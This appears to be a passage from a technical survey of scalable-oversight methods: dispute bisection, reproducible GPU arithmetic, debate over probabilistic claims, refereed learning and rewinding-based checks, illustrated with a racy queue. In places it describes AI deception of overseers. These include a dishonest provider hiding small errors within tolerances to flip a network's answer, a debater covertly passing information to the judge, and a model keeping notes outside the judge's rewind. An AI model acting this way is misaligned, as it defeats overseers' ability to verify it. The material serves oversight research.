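A trace of 1,048,576 steps takes exactly 20 rounds, because that number is 2²⁰. Suppose the parties first differ at step 700,000.

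| Round | Judge compares the states after step | Do they match? | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | No | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 1 (step 700,000) |

Doubling the length of the trace adds only one round. Nehab and Teixeira tested a variant for many parties on a program of about 10.2 billion instructions, which would take 34 rounds with plain halving. In their test, one honest party defeated 300 dishonest ones.

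The judge never needs the whole memory. Each party builds a Merkle tree by hashing every value in its memory, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains at the top. To prove one value, a party supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 30 hashes for a memory of a billion values.

A dishonest party gains nothing by lying about the intermediate states. Whatever it answers, there is still a stretch of the computation whose start both parties accept and whose end they dispute. That stretch shrinks until it is a single step, which the dishonest party has got wrong. But if both parties are dishonest, the judge may accept a wrong answer, because B wins whenever A's step fails the check.

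### When honest parties disagree

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that dispute protocols of this kind rely on any two correct runs giving the same output. The search also requires honest parties' runs to go through identical states. Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, settles disputes by rerunning one processor instruction. Optimism's *Fault proof VM* explains that the network's program must therefore produce the same trace every time, as well as the same result.

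Ordinary addition can break this condition. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but just above that it can store only even ones. Suppose two machines add 16,777,216, 1 and 1.

- **Left to right.** 16,777,216 + 1 is 16,777,217, which the format can't store. It is exactly halfway between two numbers that the format can store, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216. The same thing happens with the second 1, so the total is 16,777,216.
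- **Small numbers first.** 1 + 1 is 2, and 16,777,216 + 2 is 16,777,218, which the format stores exactly.

GPUs split long sums among many threads, and different GPU models split them differently. This changes the order of addition, so two honest parties running the same neural network often get slightly different numbers. The judge's search would narrow their dispute to one of these additions, and the judge would then redo it in one of the two orders and wrongly rule against the party that used the other. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for checking the output of AI models, warns that a single differing bit would make it impossible to tell honest disagreement from dishonesty.

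Rounding has already caused problems for executable counterexamples. VNN-COMP is an annual competition for tools that try to prove that a neural network meets a specification or to find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an input that violated the specification on the tool's machine might not violate it on the organisers'.

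### Verde: the same order on every machine

One fix is to make every machine add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this for neural networks with a library called RepOps, and adapts the search for the disputed step to the way networks are trained.

In Verde's first phase, the judge looks for the first training step on which the parties differ. Hashing a large model after every step would be slow, so the parties save only occasional checkpoints. Say the training takes 8,000 steps and each party saves a checkpoint every 400. The judge finds the first checkpoint that differs, and the parties rerun the 400 steps before it, this time saving every 20. The judge again finds the first difference, and the parties rerun the 20 steps before it, saving every step. They have then repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the training. More frequent checkpoints reduce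 the repeated work but need more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes.

The second phase searches within that training step, which consists of many operators, such as matrix multiplications. Each party sends one hash per operator, covering its type, connections, inputs and outputs. The judge checks that these hashes agree with what the party submitted in the first phase, then finds the first operator on which the two lists differ. What happens next depends on the difference:

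- If the parties disagree about which operator belongs there or how it connects to the others, the judge looks at the agreed description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the judge asks for proof that it came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operator.
- If they disagree about an output, the judge reruns the operator or divides it into smaller pieces and continues the search.

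The judge needs to do some of the model's calculations only when an output is disputed. Running a single operator takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the whole model.

RepOps fixes the order of operations only where it affects the result. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, and a GPU can calculate many entries at once without changing any of them. RepOps allows this, but adds the terms within each entry one after another. This leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused, so the work takes longer.

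| Model and GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The paper's figures for the extra time on large matrix products alone are inconsistent. They are below 30% in the introduction, 30% to 60% in a later passage, and about 35% on one GPU and 60% to 70% on another in the benchmarks.

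Two parties must also do the same work. Each takes 58% longer than an ordinary run of the small Llama model, so together they use about 3.2 times as much computation. A cryptographic proof of the result would take far more, which Arun and colleagues estimate at 10,000 times the computation of the program itself or more. A more serious limitation is that the 2025 version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU and with 32-bit numbers, while developers train large models on many GPUs and often at lower precision.

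Slowing the calculation may be unnecessary if the parties record enough about how they did it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of the apparent randomness in running language models on Nvidia GPUs comes from adding numbers in different but fixed orders. Repeated runs gave identical bits when the GPU model, software versions, model weights, division of work between GPUs and number of requests processed together stayed the same. A judge who knows these details can reproduce the result on matching hardware or with a program that imitates the GPU's rounding.

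The exception was software that uses atomic additions, in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive. That order changes from run to run, so no list of settings is enough to reproduce it. Cankaya found atomic additions in only a few programs for running models, but they are more common in training.

### TAO: accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets machines add numbers in different orders and accepts results that are close enough. A provider publishes a neural network's output, which stands unless somebody challenges it within a set time. A challenger reruns the network and opens a dispute if the outputs differ by more than a tolerance.

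The provider then divides the network's operators into consecutive groups. The challenger reruns the groups and picks the first one whose output is outside the tolerance. The provider then divides that group again. With two groups per round, disputes over networks of 1,000 to 5,000 operators took 11 to 13 rounds. In total, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of running the network once.

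Yao and colleagues set a separate tolerance for each operator. They ran each network on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded how far each operator's results differed between GPUs, and tripled the largest differences. These tolerances guide the search. Once the search reaches a single operator, the challenger chooses between two final checks.

The first check uses a mathematical limit on rounding error. For a sum of n numbers added one after another, the worst possible error is

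(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For 16,777,216 + 1 + 1, this comes to almost exactly 2. The check therefore accepts both honest answers, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. It also accepts 16,777,220, which no order of addition can produce, so a dishonest provider could get away with that answer.

Worst-case limits on rounding error become very loose for long sums, because real rounding errors partly cancel out. Yao and colleagues therefore use a statistical limit that grows with the square root of the number of terms. It holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if the errors are independent and average zero. For a sum of 10,000 numbers, it is about 25 times tighter than the worst-case limit.

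The second check is a majority vote among several machines, each of which reruns the operator and compares the provider's output with the measured tolerances. For the two language models tested, these tolerances are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical limits. But the judge has to trust that most of the voters are honest, whereas the original method needs only one honest party.

Yao and colleagues simulated a dishonest provider trying to make a network choose a particular wrong answer by adding small errors throughout it, all within the tolerances. Under the statistical limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded, depending on the target, and no attacks on two smaller networks did. Under the measured tolerances, none of the 1,250 attacks on each network succeeded, even when the tolerances were three times looser.

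This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the attacks had a hard target. On Qwen3-8B, the wrong answers started on average roughly 18 to 26 points behind the model's first choice in raw score, and the failed attacks under the measured tolerances narrowed that gap by about 0.8 points. An attacker might well be able to swap the top two words when their scores are less than 0.8 points apart, meaning the first is at most about twice as probable as the second. Yao and colleagues suggest that all parties agree in advance on a fixed rule for choosing between near-ties.

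A tolerance can also make contradictory claims look correct. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the required conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove that a network obeyed its specification while another received credit for a counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Since 2026, the organisers have run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the resulting output breaks the specification only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a rival that found no violation. A judge in a debate could likewise treat a near miss as an honest mistake by the challenger without ruling against the defender.

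### Applying the search to a disputed race

None of these papers applies its protocol to a disputed race, so what follows is reasoning from them and not a tested method.

Suppose the challenger has recorded the thread schedule of a run in which the queue lost an item. If both debaters use that schedule and every other recorded input, each step has only one correct result, so they should produce the same trace. The challenger says the replay ends with 9,999 items, and the defender says 10,000. If the run has about a million instructions, the judge can find the first one on which they differ in 20 rounds. At that instruction, thread 6 might read the slot number, which the challenger reports as 4,217 and the defender as 4,218. The judge looks up the value in the memory that both accepted one step earlier and sees which of them is wrong.

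The queue test takes only a second, so the judge might as well replay all of it. The search is worth doing when a run lasts days or needs more memory than the judge has.

Honest debaters would agree on the whole trace, including the count of 9,999, but might still disagree about whether the queue was at fault. Comparing their traces can't settle this because the traces are identical, and rerunning single instructions can't because the processor carried out each one correctly.

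The judge can instead search the agreed trace for the first moment when an item is missing. Once a thread has deposited an item, that item should be either in a slot or already delivered. At the halfway point, the judge asks the challenger to name a deposited item that is neither, and the defender can answer by showing where it is. If an item is missing, the judge searches the first half, and otherwise the second. This works because an overwritten item never comes back. If it could, the judge might search the wrong half. The search ends at the instruction where thread 6 overwrites thread 3's item.

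Without a recording, the judge may have no common trace to search. Two honest runs of the queue test will soon differ, because thread 3 happens to run next on one machine and thread 6 on the other. The judge's search would stop at that harmless difference and reveal nothing about the lost item.

Forcing every machine to use the same order, as RepOps does for addition, would create a common trace but could hide the fault. Optimism's *Multithreaded Cannon Fault Proof Virtual Machine* describes a simulated computer that works this way. It runs threads in a fixed order, switches after at most 100,000 instructions, and calculates the time from the number of steps, so each program has only one schedule for a given input. If that schedule never includes the switch that makes the queue lose an item, an honest challenger could lose the debate.

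A tolerance doesn't work either. TAO can allow small differences because they rarely affect the result, but here the error in dispute is a count of 9,999 instead of 10,000, and a tolerance of one item would allow it. Recording the hardware and software settings isn't enough, because thread order, like the order of atomic additions, can change while every setting stays the same. The debaters need a record of the order itself, and even then they can establish only what happened in one run, not the failure rate.

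## Debate protocols for claims about probabilities

Comparing traces can show what happened in one run of the queue test, but the challenger also claims that the queue loses an item about once in 2,000 runs. Since 2023, several papers in complexity theory have described how a weak judge could check claims about probabilities, or about more outcomes than it could examine itself. None of these papers discusses software failures, so this section's conclusions about the queue are untested inferences from their theorems.

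### Debating a computation that involves chance

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a procedure of T steps, each of which writes a 0 or a 1. Some steps consult an oracle, a black box that anyone can query but not look inside, and whose answers may vary at random. The oracle usually represents human judgement, because people may answer the same question differently. For the queue, the oracle would be one run of the test, returning 1 for a lost item and 0 for a pass.

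Debater A claims that the procedure ends in a 1 with probability at least 2/3, and debater B disputes this. They build one random run together:

1. A states the probability that the next digit is a 1, given the earlier digits it depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
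3. If the result is no larger than A's stated probability, the next digit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. B may stop the debate if A's probability looks wrong. The judge then samples that one step many times and compares the share of 1s with A's figure. B wins if the difference reaches a fixed tolerance, and A wins if it doesn't.
5. If B never stops the debate, the last digit decides it, and A wins if that digit is 1.

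The second step prevents a dishonest debater from picking convenient random outcomes, a problem Irving and colleagues had noted. If either debater's number is truly random, the result is random too, whatever the other debater does.

If A's claim is true, an honest A wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. If the true probability is below 1/3, A wins at most 40% of the time against an honest B. Repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority verdict raises the judge's reliability to roughly 95%. The theorem gives no guarantee when the true probability is between 1/3 and 2/3.

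### What the judge's check costs

A could shade every probability by an amount too small to notice, and over many steps the shading might change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this danger with a number K, called the Lipschitz constant. Let M(O) be the procedure's output with oracle O, and let O′ be any other oracle. K must satisfy

|P(M(O) = 1) − P(M(O′) = 1)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′)

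where the difference is in the probability of answering 1 to any one question. If no answer's probability moves by more than 0.001, the probability of a final 1 moves by less than 0.001 × K. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up. The judge tolerates errors below 1/(4d) and draws

192 × d² × ln 100

samples of the disputed step. This number gives the judge at least a 98% chance of estimating the step's probability to within 1/(8d). Even when K is 1, the tolerance is 1 in 600 and the judge needs about 20 million samples.

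*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with the same constants. These are not the best possible, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same assurance with a sixth of the samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different constants in a computer-checked version of the proof, and advise readers in doubt to trust those. Whichever constants are used, the theorem's bound on the judge's samples grows with the square of K, so it guarantees a saving over carrying out the whole procedure only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

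Holland and colleagues show that the tolerance also lets A win while slightly adjusting its probabilities to pass the judge information unrelated to the dispute. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that B also look for small errors that persist over many rounds.

### The queue under this protocol

The challenger, playing A, needs a claim with a probability above 2/3. Suppose the procedure runs the queue test 3,000 times and outputs 1 if any run loses an item. With a failure rate p of 1 in 2,000, the probability of a 1 is

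1 − (1 − 1/2,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

For a sound queue, the probability of a 1 is 0, so the procedure separates the two cases well. But when p is close to 0, a tiny increase in p raises that probability by about 3,000 times as much, so K has to be 3,000.

| Version of the claim | K | Tolerance | Judge's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any procedure with K = 1, for comparison | 1 | 1 in 600 | 20 million |
| At least one failure in 3,000 runs | 3,000 | 1 in 1.8 million | 179 trillion |
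| The least sensitive claim about whole runs | 667 | 1 in 400,000 | 8.9 trillion |
| 3,000 runs, with each run split into two stages | 150 | 1 in 90,000 | 448 billion |

At one second per run, 179 trillion samples would take 5.7 million years. The judge itself could do all 3,000 runs of the procedure in 50 minutes.

Rewording the claim can't lower K below about 667. Any procedure that tells the two queues apart must output 1 at least 2/3 of the time for the faulty queue and at most 1/3 of the time for the sound one. So its output probability changes by at least 1/3 when p changes by 1/2,000, which means K must be at least 2,000/3.

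Splitting each run into stages helps more. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 1 start-up in 20 places the threads badly and that 1 run in 100 after such a start-up loses an item. If the oracle answers separately about the start-up and the run that follows, neither probability is tiny and K falls to 150. The protocol still takes far more work than 3,000 ordinary runs.

Better constants would not help, because all 3,000 steps are alike. At each one, the challenger says the next run will fail with probability 1/2,000. If the defender stops the debate there, the judge has to find out whether a run fails once in 2,000 times or never, which is the debaters' original disagreement. Stopping at a single step helps only when that step is easier to check than the whole computation.

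Brown-Cohen and colleagues have such computations in mind. In their example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and decides which studies have clear flaws. If the opponent objects to excluding one study, the judge only has to ask human raters about that study. A comparable software claim would concern a long random simulation in which no single step matters much. Systems near a tipping point are poor candidates, because a small change in the probabilities can reverse the outcome, which makes K large.

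The theorem also assumes that repeated samples are independent, which runs after a single start-up may not be.

### What debate cannot do without replay

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) prove a limit in *Refereed Learning* which suggests that even a cleverer protocol would not let the judge make far fewer runs. Canetti had earlier helped design refereed delegation, the method of finding a single disputed step. In *Refereed Learning*, a judge must choose the better of two models that predict some ground truth, with help from two debaters, at least one of whom is honest. Consulting the ground truth is expensive. For models that predict how proteins interact, for example, each check may take a laboratory experiment.

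A judge that sees the truth only at randomly drawn points needs a number of samples proportional to 1/η to keep the chosen model's error within η of the better one's, however the debate proceeds. The proof uses two models, one of them exactly right, that differ only at a single point, which a random draw hits with probability η. The dishonest debater says whatever an honest debater would say if the other model were right. The judge therefore hears the same debate whichever model is right, and can't tell which one is until it draws that point.

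The same reasoning applies to a queue whose failures nobody can replay, if the debaters argue only from runs they report. A dishonest defender of a faulty queue can copy an honest defender of a sound one, and a dishonest challenger of a sound queue can copy an honest challenger who has seen failures. The judge can then learn whether the queue is faulty only by running it independently.

Suppose the judge wants to be right at least two times in three, whichever is true. If it sees no failure, it may call the queue faulty at most a third of the time, or it would condemn too many sound queues. With a chance s of seeing a failure in a faulty queue, the judge is right about that queue with probability at most

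s + (1 − s)/3

For this to reach 2/3, s must be at least 1/2. At a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, that takes 1,386 runs. A debate about unrepeatable runs can't reduce that number, though an argument from the code might.

### Checking a rate with one or two runs

The limit no longer applies if the judge can choose which outcomes to check, and deterministic scheduling makes this possible. If a scheduler or simulator derives every choice from a seed, each seed always gives the same result, either a pass or a lost item. The failure rate is then the share of seeds that fail.

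Canetti and colleagues' protocol moves nearly all the checking to the debaters. The judge asks both of them for each value it needs. If they agree, it accepts the answer. The first time they disagree, it checks that value itself, and from then on it believes whichever debater was right. The proof requires a deterministic oracle, since otherwise an honest debater's answer might not match the judge's check.

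In the queue debate, both sides could first agree on the program and the scheduler, and the judge could then draw 20,000 seeds at random. Both debaters run all of them. Suppose the challenger reports that the queue loses an item on ten seeds, and the defender reports that it never does. The judge runs one of the ten. If an item disappears, the defender's report was wrong, and the judge accepts the challenger's figure of 10 in 20,000.

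This is safe if one debater is honest throughout, but the challenger might have found one real failure and invented the other nine. Canetti and colleagues suggest a second check, in which the losing debater points out a wrong answer that the winner gave. When the failure is rare, the judge can also run all ten disputed seeds. The judge doesn't need to check the seeds that both debaters report as passes, because a challenger has no reason to hide a failure.

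For more seeds, Canetti and colleagues' certifiable sum protocol confirms a total over a huge number of values by repeated halving, much like the search for a disputed step. Suppose that of 16 seeds numbered 0 to 15, seeds 3, 9 and 14 fail, and a dishonest debater claims four failures. In each round, the dishonest debater must say how many failures are in each half, and the honest debater picks a half where the count is wrong.

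| Round | Dishonest debater's counts | Half the honest debater disputes | True count there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in seeds 0–7, 3 in seeds 8–15 | 8–15 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 in seeds 8–11, 2 in seeds 12–15 | 12–15 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 in seeds 12–13, 1 in seeds 14–15 | 12–13 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 in seed 12, 0 in seed 13 | 12 | 0 |

The judge runs seed 12, sees it pass and rejects the claim. If a total is overstated, at least one of its halves is too, so the dishonest debater can't avoid being caught. The judge tests each debater's total this way, which takes two runs.

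With 1,048,576 seeds, each test takes 20 rounds. Running every seed, at one second each, would take a debater about 12 days on one machine or about three hours on 100. If 524 runs fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 1 in 2,180 to 1 in 1,840. The judge gets this precise estimate from two runs of its own, assuming at least one debater is honest.

As with any forced schedule, the estimate is weak evidence of how often the queue fails on the named machine. If the scheduler misses a source of variation, honest debaters may also disagree about a seed's result, and the judge's single run may wrongly discredit one of them. The judge should therefore run a few seeds several times before the debate begins.

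### Drawing fair samples from a rare set

Some schedules are so rare that even a million random seeds might include none. Suppose the challenger's rule is that a schedule loses an item exactly when two threads read the same slot number before either advances it, while the defender predicts that every schedule passes. The predictions differ only on the schedules that the rule flags, so those are the ones worth testing.

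Canetti and colleagues provide a way to draw fair samples from such a set, which they call certifiable sampling. If all schedules are equally likely, it works like this:

1. The debaters put every possible schedule in an agreed order, and the judge uses certifiable sum to confirm how many the rule flags.
2. The judge picks a random number i between 1 and that total.
3. The debaters name the i-th flagged schedule.
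4. The judge confirms that the rule flags it, and uses certifiable sum again to confirm that exactly i − 1 flagged schedules come before it.

Only one schedule can pass both checks, so neither debater can influence the choice. If the rule flagged seeds 3, 9 and 14 in the example above and the judge picked the number 2, the debaters would have to name the second flagged seed, which is 9.

The judge then compares the predictions with the results on the sampled schedules. One debater predicts a lost item and the other a pass, so exactly one is right about each schedule. By the paper's formula, 432 samples are enough to choose, with 95% confidence, a prediction that is wrong at most twice as often as the better one. The debaters can do all but one of those runs. Sampling tests the challenger's explanation of the fault however rare the flagged schedules are, and it prevents the challenger from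 choosing an unrepresentative example.

The drawback is the work it demands of the debaters. To count the flagged schedules, they may have to apply the rule to every schedule, and the number of schedules doubles with each extra bit needed to describe one. For the full queue test, with eight threads and at least 30,000 steps, that number is about 27,000 digits long, so the debaters would have to shrink the test or agree on a limited pool of seeds.

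Canetti and colleagues prove that this exponential work is unavoidable in general if the debaters can question the two models but not see inside them. If the debaters can read the models' code, the task is still at least roughly as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true. No known algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length.

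The debaters have much less work when both models depend on only a few known digits of the input. If each model depends on j digits, the debaters need to try at most 2²ʲ combinations, or about a million when j is 10. This shortcut might work for races, since many depend on the order of only a few steps. Someone would first have to find a way to describe schedules so that those few steps correspond to a few digits.

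### Checking a single AI system

Everything so far relies on an honest debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) regard this reliance as a weakness, along with the assumptions that the debaters are equally able and have the right incentives. They ask whether a judge could instead check one AI system that might be lying.

The judge can't efficiently check some computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every one of a million answers, a single false answer can change it, so the judge would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

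The basic check has three parts:

1. The AI system fixes a complete list of the oracle's answers.
2. It proves that the claimed output follows from that list, using known methods for checking ordinary computations.
3. The judge compares randomly chosen answers on the list with the oracle itself.

If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false. By the same arithmetic as for repeated runs, checking about 3/ε answers at random gives the judge a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer.

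The system must not be able to change its list once it learns which answers the judge will check. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for robust computations uses cryptography to prevent this. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the ability of whoever runs an AI model to save its state and restore it later. The judge saves the model's state once the list is fixed and asks for one answer. The judge then restores the saved state and asks for another answer. Restoring the state erases the first question from the model's memory, so the model can't adapt its second answer to it. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't restore.

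Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the small digit classifier from the original debate experiment, which guesses a digit from six pixels. They gave it up to 67 million random selections of pixels from one image and asked whether most of its guesses were a particular digit. The median ε was about 0.3, so a large share of the guesses would have had to be false to change the answer. The judge checked about 76 guesses, whatever the total, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. With 67 million selections, the judge took about an eighth as long as counting all the guesses directly, and the AI system took about 60 times as long.

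A verdict about a rare failure is not robust, because it may depend on a single run. If only one of 3,000 runs lost an item, changing the answer for that run reverses the verdict on "at least one run lost an item", so the judge would have to check all 3,000.

A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the claim is that at least 262 of the 1,048,576 seeds fail, which is half the expected number. Changing 263 of the 524 failures to passes would reverse the verdict, so ε is about 1 in 4,000. The judge then needs about 12,000 checks for 95% confidence, twice the 5,990 runs needed to find the failure directly. No threshold can do better than direct testing, because changing every failure to a pass makes a faulty queue's record identical to a sound one's, and this changes only a fraction p of the answers. So ε must be smaller than p, and the judge needs more than about 3/p checks.

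Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs only one query and doesn't require robustness. It requires an oracle that a low-degree polynomial can represent. The debaters could build such a polynomial from a table of passes and failures, but the judge would have to evaluate it at a random point. That value generally depends on every entry in the table, so the judge would have to run every seed to compute it.

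Raising the failure rate with a controlled scheduler would make the verdict robust, but it would also make the protocol unnecessary. If 30% of runs fail, nine ordinary runs give the judge a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge in their experiment could likewise have estimated the majority from a small random sample without any help. Their protocol is meant for computations that process the answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions. A search for the machine setting that causes a failure is one such computation, because each round of tests depends on the last. A single AI system could run this search and the judge could check it with little work, provided that the failure is common under the tested conditions and every round has a clear result.

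## The burden of proof for an alleged rare failure

If nobody can replay the queue's failure, the judge needs more than a thousand runs to check an alleged rate of 1 in 2,000, however well the debaters argue. The debaters will disagree about who should do the runs, how many are enough and who wins if the results are inconclusive.

### An allegation that runs can test

No finite number of clean runs can refute a challenger's claim that the patched queue can lose an item, because the next run might still fail. The judge can test the claim if the challenger states a failure rate, for example that the queue loses an item in at least one in 2,000 runs on average of the named test on the named machine. If that is true, 5,990 runs will all pass at most 5% of the time.

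An allegation is testable only if it includes the conditions of the run, a minimum failure rate and the result that counts as a failure. If the minimum rate is p, the judge needs about 3/p clean runs to reject the allegation. A high rate therefore takes few runs to test but is easy to refute, while a low one may take more runs than the judge can carry out. The judge still shouldn't insist on a high rate, because real failures can be as rare as those that Kim and colleagues found in Qiskit.

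The defender's claim needs a similar adjustment, because a test may occasionally fail even if the queue is sound. Suppose unrelated crashes, such as the machine running out of memory, end 1 run in 100,000. The judge must then decide whether the test fails in 1 run in 2,000 or 1 in 100,000. If the judge ignores crashes and counts only runs in which a numbered item goes missing, the rate of unrelated failures falls and each failure becomes stronger evidence that the queue is faulty.

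### How much each result should count

A failed run has a probability of 1/2,000 on the challenger's claim and 1/100,000 on the defender's. The likelihood ratio, which compares the two, is therefore 50 to 1 in the challenger's favour. A pass favours the defender, but only by 0.99999/0.9995, or about 1.0005 to 1. If the runs are independent, the judge can multiply their ratios. After n runs of which k fail, the ratio in the challenger's favour is

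50ᵏ × (0.9995/0.99999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

To turn the likelihood ratio into a probability, the judge also needs prior odds, which are the odds of the allegation before seeing any runs. If the judge starts by giving the allegation a 10% chance, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

| Judge's runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the challenger is right |
|---|---|---|
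| 1 run, which fails | 50 to 1 for the challenger | 85% |
| 100 runs, all clean | 1.05 to 1 for the defender | 9.6% |
| 2,000 runs, all clean | 2.7 to 1 for the defender | 4.0% |
| 6,000 runs, all clean | 19 to 1 for the defender | 0.6% |
| 6,000 runs, one failure | 2.6 to 1 for the challenger | 23% |
| 6,000 runs, two failures | 132 to 1 for the challenger | 94% |

A starting probability of 10% is realistic for a suspected race, because it lies between the REINS agent's success rates with and without records of real runs. The debaters' arguments about the code matter mainly in setting this probability. A race detector's report about the slot number should raise it a great deal, and a proof that no two threads can get the same slot should lower it.

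The calculation compares only two failure rates. If the queue fails once in 50,000 runs, there is an 89% chance that 6,000 runs will all pass. The judge would then be right to reject the allegation that the queue fails once in 2,000 runs, but wrong to conclude that it has no fault.

### Weighing the harm of a wrong verdict

A judge who has to approve or reject the patch must also consider what each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that the queue is faulty, F the harm of approving a faulty queue and S the harm of rejecting a sound one. Rejecting the patch is better when P × F is greater than (1 − P) × S, which means when

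P > S / (S + F)

If lost items would cost the company $1 million and a needless rejection would cost $10,000 in delays, the threshold is about 1%. A judge who starts with a 10% probability that the failure is real should reject the patch unless the defender produces evidence, and 4,913 clean runs would be enough. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the same judge should approve the patch unless the challenger produces evidence. Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends on both the harms and the prior odds.

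Zhu and colleagues use a similar formula to decide whether to rerun a failed database test or send it to an engineer, and include the cost of the rerun. The threshold is useful only if the probabilities are accurate. In their experiments, a model's probabilities became less reliable as conditions changed. Correcting them cut the total cost of its decisions by 35%, with the threshold unchanged. An overconfident judge's probabilities would need the same kind of correction.

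When both debaters accept that a fault is real, its importance still depends on the product. Suppose it affects one operation in a million. A payment system that handles 10 million payments a day would get about ten wrong. If each takes $200 to find and correct, the fault costs $730,000 a year, which easily justifies blocking the release for a $20,000 repair. An online game with 10 million matches a day would also have about ten failures a day. If each one only interrupts a match and costs 10 cents in lost goodwill, the total is $365 a year, and the developers could reasonably release the game as it is.

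### When to stop testing

If an item disappears on the third of 6,000 planned runs, completing the rest is wasteful. But stopping whenever the results look convincing makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) reports a simulation in which tests designed to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so up to 15% of the time when the user could stop at will.

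*Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) describes a test by the statistician Abraham Wald as the most straightforward remedy. The judge updates the likelihood ratio after every run and stops when it reaches a limit in either direction. To keep the risk of each kind of error near 5%, both limits should be 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. For the queue, this gives the following rule:

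- If the first failure comes within 1,975 runs, the challenger wins.
- If the first 6,008 runs all pass, the defender wins.
- If the first failure comes between those points, the judge continues. A second failure by run 9,957 decides the case for the challenger. If there is still no second failure by run 13,991, the defender wins. If it comes between those two points, the judge keeps going in the same way.

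If the alleged rate is correct, there is a 50% chance that the test will end within 1,386 runs. The test usually takes all 6,008 runs if the queue is sound. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) used Wald's test to check whether AI agents had become worse after an update, and found that the test needed 78% fewer runs than a fixed-length test.

With e-values, the judge can stop at any time, for any reason. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the hypothesis in a fair game.

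Suppose the judge starts with $1 and bets against the defender's claim that the test fails at most once in 100,000 runs. Each failure multiplies the judge's money by 50 and each pass multiplies it by 0.99951. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the average multiplier is

(1/100,000) × 50 + (99,999/100,000) × 0.99951 ≈ 1

So the judge can't expect to make a profit, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the money reaches $20, the judge can reject the defender's claim with at most a 5% risk of error. This holds whenever the judge stops, because the 5% covers every moment when the money could have reached $20. The multipliers are the likelihood ratios from before. As *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains, this test is the same as Wald's without the limit in the defender's favour.

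The judge can make the opposite bet, against the challenger's claim. Each pass multiplies the money by 1.00049 and each failure divides it by 50, so it reaches $20 after 6,113 runs without a failure.

A challenger can't win by running a sound queue until something goes wrong. An unrelated crash will come after 100,000 runs on average, but by then the judge's original dollar will have shrunk so much that multiplying it by 50 still leaves almost nothing. This protection works only if the debaters agree on both rates beforehand and the judge knows about every run, and a dishonest challenger may try to hide some. Because e-values allow testing to stop at any time, they generally need more data than a fixed-length test to detect the same effect.

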